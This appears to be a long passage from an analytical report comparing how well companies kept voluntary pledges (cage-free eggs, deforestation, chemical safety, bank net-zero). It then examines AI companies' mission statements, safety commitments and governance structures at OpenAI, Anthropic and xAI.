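| IHG (hotels) | 99.2% of US hotels aligned with the pledge in 2025 | 0% in Greater China |
| Marriott (managed hotels) | 90.8% of US egg spending in 2025 | 59.1% in Greater China |
| Unilever | 100% in Europe and North America | 7% in Asia and Oceania (2023) |

The companies responded in different ways. Unilever said it would end its global commitment. Kraft Heinz, which had been open about missing its emissions target, issued a policy promising cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe. Sodexo, a catering company, moved its deadline to as late as 2035 in countries with little supply.

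These comparisons are useful because the company, its leaders and the wording of the pledge are the same on both sides. The gap between IHG's two figures suggests that sincerity alone doesn't determine whether a pledge is kept. Caputo and Sun (2026) studied hotel companies and attribute such differences to regulation, local supply and who does the buying, since a hotel brand can't simply order a franchise owner to change suppliers. Faunalytics' *Cage-Free Hotel Pledges Mean Little Without Strong Regulation*, which summarises research on hotels in nine countries, ranks regulation first. Guests don't choose a hotel for its eggs, so customers put little pressure on hotels, though supermarkets may face more.

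Mukha (2026), in *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China*, likewise reports that most companies have not met their commitments there. But Marriott's 59% shows that a foreign hotel company can buy many cage-free eggs in China, so scarce supply can explain only part of IHG's shortfall.

### Deforestation

In 2010 the Consumer Goods Forum, an association of about 400 retailers and manufacturers, pledged to help end deforestation by 2020. The pledge didn't specify whether the deadline was the start or the end of 2020, and each company could set its own dates, according to The Himalayan Times' *Can global corporations meet 2020 no-deforestation pledge?* (2019). The goal was zero "net" deforestation, and under the forum's definition companies could offset some lost forest by planting trees elsewhere (Forest Trends, 2019).

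In 2020, no company could say it had removed deforestation from its supply chain, and many had not tried, as the forum's own sustainability director conceded in *Hundreds of Companies Promised to Help Save Forests. Did They?*. FoodNavigator's *Food giants launch new deforestation pledge after missing 2020 objectives* (2020) quoted the forum's explanation that its approach "was not agile enough". The forum started a new coalition. Taylor (2020) reported that green groups were sceptical, but the members seem to have faced no other consequences.

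Many companies then set targets for 2025. Nearly half of the 500 companies with the most influence over deforestation had at least one such target, according to Rinnovabili, an environmental news site. The research group Global Canopy has assessed such companies every year since 2014. It concludes in *Data shows regulation drives action* (2026) that companies missed these targets too, though it doesn't count how many pledges each company met.

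The nearest substitute is the share of companies reporting that most of their supply of a commodity is deforestation-free. The table gives this share for six of the nine commodities that Global Canopy covers, as a percentage of the companies that produce or buy each one.

| Commodity | Have a commitment on deforestation | Report that over half their volume is free of deforestation |
|---|---|---|
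| Palm oil | 76% | 40% |
| Timber | 75% | 14% |
| Cocoa | 56% | 9% |
| Pulp and paper | 54% | 13% |
| Soy | 48% | 7% |
| Beef | 39% | 7% |

Palm oil, which was targeted by high-profile campaigns before 2010 and has a well-established certification scheme, stands out. Beef, the biggest driver of deforestation according to Mongabay's *Corporate giants fall short on forest protection commitments* (2025), is near the bottom on both measures. Global Canopy uses only what companies put on their websites, so it may miss a company that knows its soy is deforestation-free but doesn't publish this.

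Dropping a pledge has been less common than ignoring it. In the latest assessment, 14 of the 500 companies had weakened or removed a commitment or left a certification scheme. One of them, Inspire Brands, is also among the ten companies with unmet egg pledges in Asia. Another 24 companies have never published a commitment on deforestation. Land O'Lakes is one of these, so although it counts as a failure in the egg records, it can't be counted as breaking a deforestation pledge.

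The Amazon Soy Moratorium of 2006 worked much better for years. Traders agreed not to buy soy grown on newly cleared land in the Amazon, and satellite images showed which farms had cleared land. Gibbs and colleagues (2015), in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, found that the share of new soy fields in the region that had replaced forest fell from nearly 30% in the two years before the agreement to about 1% by 2014. Farmers who cleared land lost their main buyers, a larger penalty than any in the Consumer Goods Forum's pledge. But the agreement was voluntary, and the Brazilian soy industry's association withdrew in January 2026.

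Global Canopy argues that companies respond most to the prospect of law. An EU regulation due to apply from the end of 2026 will require importers to trace goods such as coffee and cocoa and show that they are deforestation-free. In 2025, 68 of the 500 companies cited the regulation in their public documents, and the share with some published means of tracing their supplies rose from 42% to 47%. Global Canopy campaigns for the regulation, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and tracing supplies is only a step towards preventing deforestation. But companies name the law as their reason, and they have little motive to make that up.

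### An industry code without penalties

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is an older test that used a general code of conduct instead of a numerical target. The American industry association adopted it in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to follow the code, but for years no outsiders audited them and the association had no real penalties for those that ignored it.

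*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used the federal government's register of toxic releases to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and after joining, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) compared members' plants with similar non-member plants and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

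The same two researchers found a much better result on safety, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that the programme cut accidents at members' plants by more than half. A code without penalties plausibly works better where companies already have a strong reason to follow it. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and may kill its staff, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution.

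The association made outside audits a condition of membership in the mid-2000s. All three studies use data from before then, so they are evidence about a voluntary code in its weakest form and can't show whether the audits helped.

### Banks' net-zero pledges

Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which began in 2021 under the United Nations, promised to cut the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for 2030. Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, and the other five of the six largest American banks had followed by early January. In April 2025 the remaining members dropped the rule that tied their targets to limiting warming to 1.5°C. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer, and in October the members voted to close the alliance.

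None of these banks has yet missed its 2030 deadline, and several said they would keep their own targets. But the pledge may have done little while it lasted. In *Business as Usual*, Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024) found in European loan records that, compared with other banks, those with net-zero commitments neither cut lending to the industries they had singled out nor lent more for renewable energy. Their borrowers were no more likely to reduce emissions.

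Kacperczyk and Peydró (2022), in *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*, found more of an effect. High-emitting companies got less credit after their banks made climate commitments, but the companies didn't improve their environmental performance. In both studies, then, the pledges did little to reduce emissions among borrowers.

Plenty of people were watching the banks, but many of them wanted the pledge to fail. Republican officials had spent years accusing members of colluding against oil and gas companies. The largest American banks left in the weeks after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, because staying had become worse for them than leaving.

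### Which features go with fulfilment

The table compares the main cases on five features.

| Pledge | Specific? | Deadline | Outside check on results | Cost to the company | Organised watchers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Yes | 2020 | Little | Varied | Few | 61% reported success |
| Cage-free eggs | Yes | Mostly 2025 | Some | Moderate | Many | 64% kept |
| Better Chicken Commitment | Yes | Mostly 2026 | Required | Higher | Many | 6% of those due by 2025 kept |
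| Consumer Goods Forum on forests | No | 2020 | Some certification | High | Many | No company could show success |
| Responsible Care before audits | Partly | None | None | Varied | Few | Pollution fell more slowly than at non-members |
| Banking alliance | Partly | 2030 and 2050 | Little | Potentially high | On both sides | Closed before the first deadline |

Cost is the factor most clearly linked to whether companies keep their pledges. The egg and chicken pledges are both specific, and many of the same observers monitor them, but companies mostly kept the egg pledges, which were cheaper and simpler to meet. The regional gap also fits this explanation, since companies met their cage-free pledges where the eggs were easy to buy. A fulfilment rate based on cheap pledges will therefore be too high for an expensive one.

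A specific promise and a deadline seem necessary for anyone to notice a failure, but the chicken pledges show that they aren't enough. Outside verification isn't enough either. The Better Chicken Commitment requires an auditor, who has nothing to check if a company never starts to carry out its pledge.

The evidence that organised monitoring makes companies keep their pledges is weaker than campaigners suggest. Companies reported meeting their emissions targets about as often as they kept their egg pledges, although hardly anyone was monitoring the emissions targets. The two rates are not closely comparable, because companies could choose emissions targets they expected to meet, while campaigners pushed many of them into the egg pledges. The better record on palm oil than on beef and the estimate from 44 countries both suggest that campaigns help. But six cases are too few to separate the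 effects of five features, especially when the law explains some of the best results.

When a company stops mentioning an emissions target, researchers can sometimes work out whether it met the target from the emissions it still reports. They can rarely do this for food pledges, because a restaurant chain that stops mentioning its pledge about chickens doesn't usually publish a list of the farms they came from.

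## How AI companies have kept their missions and pledges

The leading AI companies have made nearly every kind of purpose pledge. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations with missions to benefit humanity, and both have signed joint declarations and promised specific precautions. Most of these pledges date from 2023 or later, so there is less evidence about them than about pledges on eggs or emissions, but outsiders have already scored companies on two of the joint declarations.

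### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and labeling AI-generated images and sound. The companies also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns during training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies complied.

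In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently answered every question for each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

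The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The average score of 53% may understate how well companies kept their promises, because they got no credit for work they hadn't published, and only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. But some of the scoring was generous. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated content, partly because half of them made no image or sound models and passed automatically. Without that commitment, the overall average would be about 47%. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

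Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 got zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their text. The lower figure must be right, because with 11 zeros and no perfect scores the average could not exceed 21%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. This resembles the record on food pledges, where companies mostly kept the pledges that were cheap to keep, although secrecy probably explains some of the low security scores.

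The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed in September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fit the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. In addition, some of the later signatories mainly build on other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the study can't show whether the commitments changed their conduct.

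### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a narrower promise, recorded in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each would publish a safety framework explaining how it would test its models for severe risks and what it would do if it found them. The deadline was the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

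When the deadline came, the Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, found that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not met every part of the promise (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, press release, Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). Four more companies had joined by the time the research nonprofit METR made a later count. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published a framework, which is 60% of the 20 signatories if all twelve signed.

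The 60% rate is about the same as the share of companies that reported meeting their 2020 emissions targets. But publishing a document is much easier than cutting emissions by a quarter, so 60% is a poor result.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows why a count of documents can mislead. At the deadline it published a draft that applied only to unspecified future models, and it promised a revised version within three months. It missed that date and published the framework in August 2025, about three months late. xAI now appears in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks, alongside companies that were on time.

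According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. The Roundtable Statement never had such an effect. Bebchuk and Tallarita worried that corporate pledges would make laws less likely, but in this case the companies' documents helped legislators write them. Now that these laws exist, a company may publish a framework because the law requires it, rather than to keep a pledge.

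### Ten pledges by three companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each wrote a duty to society into their legal form, which very few large companies have done. The table lists pledges these three have made about their mission, ownership or precautions, where an outsider can say what would count as keeping the pledge. It includes both kept and dropped pledges, but most drew public attention, so the share kept would not be a usable base rate.

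| Pledge | Made | Test | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: AI that "safely benefits humanity", without needing to make money | In tax filings up to 2023 | Later filings keep the wording | Reworded in the filing for 2024 |
| OpenAI: a cap on investors' returns | 2019 | The cap stays in place | Ended in 2025 |
| OpenAI: 20% of its computing power for alignment research | July 2023 | Share used by July 2027 | Team dissolved in 2024 |
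| OpenAI: the nonprofit stays in control | May 2025 | Power over the board after conversion | Kept |
| Anthropic: an independent trust elects most directors | 2023 | Number of board seats | Kept |
| Anthropic: stronger safeguards for riskier models | September 2023 | Safeguards in place at release | Kept in May 2025, after a change to the standard |
| Anthropic: a pause if safeguards fall behind | September 2023 | A pause when the condition is met | Removed in February 2026 |
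| Anthropic: no autonomous weapons or mass surveillance under its Pentagon contract | 2025 | Refusal to drop the limits | Kept under pressure in early 2026 |
| xAI: benefit corporation status | 2023 | State register | Ended in May 2024 |
| xAI: revised safety framework within three months | February 2025 | Date of publication | About three months late |

### OpenAI's mission statement

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and American nonprofits must describe their mission in a yearly tax return. The description has some legal weight because the tax authority can use it to judge whether an organisation still deserves its tax exemption (Willison, 2026). Willison extracted the wording from each of OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024 so that readers could see each change.

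Until 2023, OpenAI described its aim as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI's tax return for 2024 left out "safely" and the phrase about financial return. According to Fortune (2026), the mission is now "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

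OpenAI had used almost the same words as the new sentence since 2018 in its charter, a public statement of principles. The charter also contains commitments on safety, so the shorter line on a tax form is weak evidence that the company cares less about safety. The loss of the phrase about financial return is more informative, because OpenAI was becoming a company that could give investors ordinary shares.

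In its charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise has never been tested. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and close enough, so it can always find that the condition hasn't been met.

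### Twenty per cent of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning AI systems much smarter than humans, that is, getting them to do what people intend. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. The pledge looked unusually strong because it specified an amount and a time frame and had a real cost.

The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing several people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

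The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The pledge would then cover 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. If the company used 500 units in 2026, 5 units would be 1% of that year's computing power, though many people who had heard "20%" would have expected 100.

The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that it has not missed the deadline. It has never published the figures, including its total computing power, that outsiders would need to check whether it is giving enough. The people who knew how much it was giving worked there, and the pledge would probably have lapsed unnoticed if they had not spoken up. The press covered OpenAI heavily, unlike most companies that missed their emissions targets, but the company did not bring the team back.

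### OpenAI's conversion

OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019 and capped what investors could earn from it, with any excess going to the nonprofit. In December 2024 it proposed turning that arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Former employees and charities petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose (Fortune, 2025).

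In May 2025 OpenAI changed its plan and promised that the nonprofit would stay in control. Chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the decision followed talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, according to Value The Markets' *OpenAI reverses course*. OpenAI completed the conversion in October 2025. The nonprofit received shares worth roughly $130 billion and still oversees the business, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025). The nonprofit can also appoint and remove the company's directors.

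OpenAI therefore kept this promise, but had made it only after regulators stepped in. It also dropped its older promise to cap returns. Altman said the cap had made sense when one company might have dominated AI, but not with many strong competitors. More competition is a reason to want to raise money more easily, but it doesn't explain why the public's claim on very large profits should shrink.

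The nonprofit's control may also be weak. When the conversion took effect, nearly the same people sat on the nonprofit's board and the company's, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. But OpenAI had to accept conditions from the attorneys general, including one that directors consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security. Because OpenAI answers to two public officials as well as its shareholders, its pledge is better protected than those of the 19 listed PBCs that Dammann studied.

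Those conditions could change. One critic told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

### Anthropic's trust

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted a company that put safety first. They made it a Delaware public benefit corporation whose charter states its purpose as developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust they later added, which holds a special class of shares. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic said their power would grow until they could elect a majority of its directors.

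The company carried this out. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the trust can elect and remove most of the board. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) puts this at four of seven seats.

The seven founders choose the remaining three directors and hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so buyers of ordinary shares can't outvote them. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Fortune had reported before the share sale that a large enough majority of investors could terminate the trust.

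The arrangement protects Anthropic's purpose well against shareholders who only want profit, but it offers poor protection if the founders change their minds. Allbirds had the same weakness. The founders' extra votes pass to ordinary shareholders once fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds their share, which could be decades away.

Going public made it easier for outsiders to sue over the duty to balance interests. Many funds could afford the required $2 million stake, which is about 24,100 shares at the offering price of $83. That is roughly 0.0001% of the company, which was valued at $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). But winning would still be very difficult, and a fund could just as well sue because it thought Anthropic was spending too much on safety.

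### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. The original text, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models outgrow its safeguards.

The policy affected at least one release. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with its third level of safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make biological or chemical weapons. These safeguards cost money and blocked some harmless requests. But Anthropic kept its promise partly by making it easier to keep. A little over a week before the launch, it narrowed the matching security standard so that it no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that handle model weights.

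On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. It said it had hoped the industry would come to agree on the risks, but this had not happened. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral promises no longer made sense when competitors were "blazing ahead".

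This argument has some force, because a pause by the most careful company would do little good if a less careful one built the same system a few months later. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company. Since October 2024 the policy had also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without such safeguards. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception when it needed to. Removing the pledge was more honest in one respect, because Anthropic told people in advance what it would do.

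According to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026), which follows TIME's report, Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises to publish safety roadmaps, issue risk reports every three to six months, and match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. TIME added that the company would delay development only if it thought that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic itself judges whether both conditions are met. The risk reports are the best part of the new policy for outsiders, who can at least check whether they come out on time and, since the policy provides for external review, whether anyone independent has read them.

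Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless. Strictly, Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge before any known case that would have required a pause. Google did the same with its ban on weapons work. For someone who joined or supported Anthropic because of the pledge, there is little difference between breaking it and withdrawing it.

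In the same weeks, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the Pentagon's use of its models, at considerable cost, so not all of its promises are worthless. The outcomes may have differed partly because refusing a customer costs a known amount of revenue, whereas pausing could lose Anthropic its place among the leading developers.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers accused the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning about it, and cited the February decision, The Next Web reported. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who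 want AI to advance faster.

People risk little by signing an open letter, as the chief executives who signed the Roundtable Statement did, and signers who disagree about almost everything in AI probably had different reasons for signing, so the number of names is weak evidence. The accusation itself is easier to check. Anthropic did drop the pause, and Mowshowitz reads its share filing as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't build it.

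Anthropic defends taking part in the AI race by arguing that a careful company should be among the leaders. Its stated purpose of "responsible development" already includes developing AI, so the wording cannot settle whether joining the race betrays the mission. Google's motto, "Don't be evil", likewise could not settle whether the company should operate in China.

Anthropic has meanwhile made new promises. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said when trading opened that the company would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. He compared the company to a driver who used to go at 60 miles an hour, could now go at 200, and chooses 90. By that comparison, the company is still moving faster than before. According to ABC News, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

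This pledge has no number or date, and Anthropic decides when it is confident enough. It is also hard to reconcile with the filing. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic will accept resident outside evaluators but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Vonk reports that the founders promised in their letter to investors to keep Claude, Anthropic's AI model, free of advertising. That promise is much easier to test because anyone who uses Claude can see whether it has ads.

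Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, treated the filing as a guide to the company's priorities and objected that it includes little about the risks to people other than investors. That is mostly a criticism of securities law, which requires companies to warn only investors.

### xAI's legal status

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, which meant it had to aim for "a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder reported that state law required xAI to publish a yearly report assessing its progress. xAI's scientific mission, to understand the universe, was loosely worded, but the reporting requirement gave the company at least one duty that an outsider could check.

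xAI ended its status as a public benefit corporation in May 2024 without announcing it. The change became widely known only in August 2025, when CNBC found it in Nevada's records, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Until then, xAI was known as a public benefit corporation, though it no longer had the legal duty that comes with the status. Fortune still listed it as one three months before CNBC's report.

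Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its founding mission. This suggests that he put little value on the legal form when it applied to his own company, though it doesn't make his case against OpenAI wrong. xAI merged into SpaceX in February 2026. It took the name SpaceXAI that July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*).

When xAI stopped being a Nevada benefit corporation, it lost little legal accountability, because such companies face almost no penalty for neglecting their purpose. It matters more that xAI gave no public reason for the change. Allbirds, Google and Anthropic changed their pledges openly, so people could judge the changes.

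### What makes AI companies different

A 2015 promise about cages still made sense in 2025 because hens needed as much space as before. AI changes much faster. In 2023 Anthropic wrote safeguards for models that did not yet exist, and some were bound to fit badly. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic's own list showed three more revisions to its policy since February. Frequent revision is reasonable for a technology like this, but it also gives a company a respectable reason to drop any promise that has become inconvenient. This should lower trust in detailed promises about models several years away, though it matters less for promises about the next release.

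Competition is another reason to trust AI companies' pledges less. A restaurant chain that buys cage-free eggs helps hens even if its rivals don't, but a company that pauses AI development alone may prevent nothing, if Anthropic is right about its competitors. Every leading developer can use this argument, and Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down by itself without help from regulators. A joint pledge with outside checks should therefore be more reliable here than a promise by one company. The Amazon soy traders kept such a pledge for years, but they could watch farms by satellite, and outsiders have no equally good way to see what happens inside an AI laboratory.

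The sums are also far larger than in most of the earlier cases. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, so at that rate the commitments equal almost 12 years of revenue. A business with bills this large will find it very hard to turn down sales for long, although Anthropic's revenue is growing fast and a company could use idle computers for safety research during a pause.

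The unusual ownership of Anthropic and OpenAI gives some reason to trust their pledges more. Investors pushed Etsy to give up its B Corp certification, and they would find it much harder to do something similar at either company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that Anthropic's legal purpose might lead some investors to value the shares lower. If so, the legal form costs the founders money, which makes it a better sign of commitment than a signed pledge. Still, the same few people at Anthropic have the power to keep or abandon the purpose.

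Founders and staff at these companies also face some of the danger from AI. The chemical industry's voluntary code worked better on accidents, which also hurt the companies, than on pollution. By that comparison, an AI company's promises about catastrophes deserve more trust than its promises about lost jobs or misled customers. The comparison is imperfect, because a chemical company can learn from an explosion and an AI developer may believe that a rival would cause the catastrophe anyway.

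Many employees joined because of the mission, and they are hard to replace. At least twice, employees have drawn public attention to the companies' pledges. Leike's account publicized the missing computing power at OpenAI, and in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei answered with an essay calling for a slowdown across the industry. Employees' willingness to speak out should raise trust a little, since it makes a broken promise more likely to become public.

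Employees who believe in a mission don't always side with the people appointed to protect it. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and within five days he was back and most of the board had left. Some employees surely thought this was best for the mission. Many also owned shares in the company, and the crisis had put a planned sale of those shares at risk.
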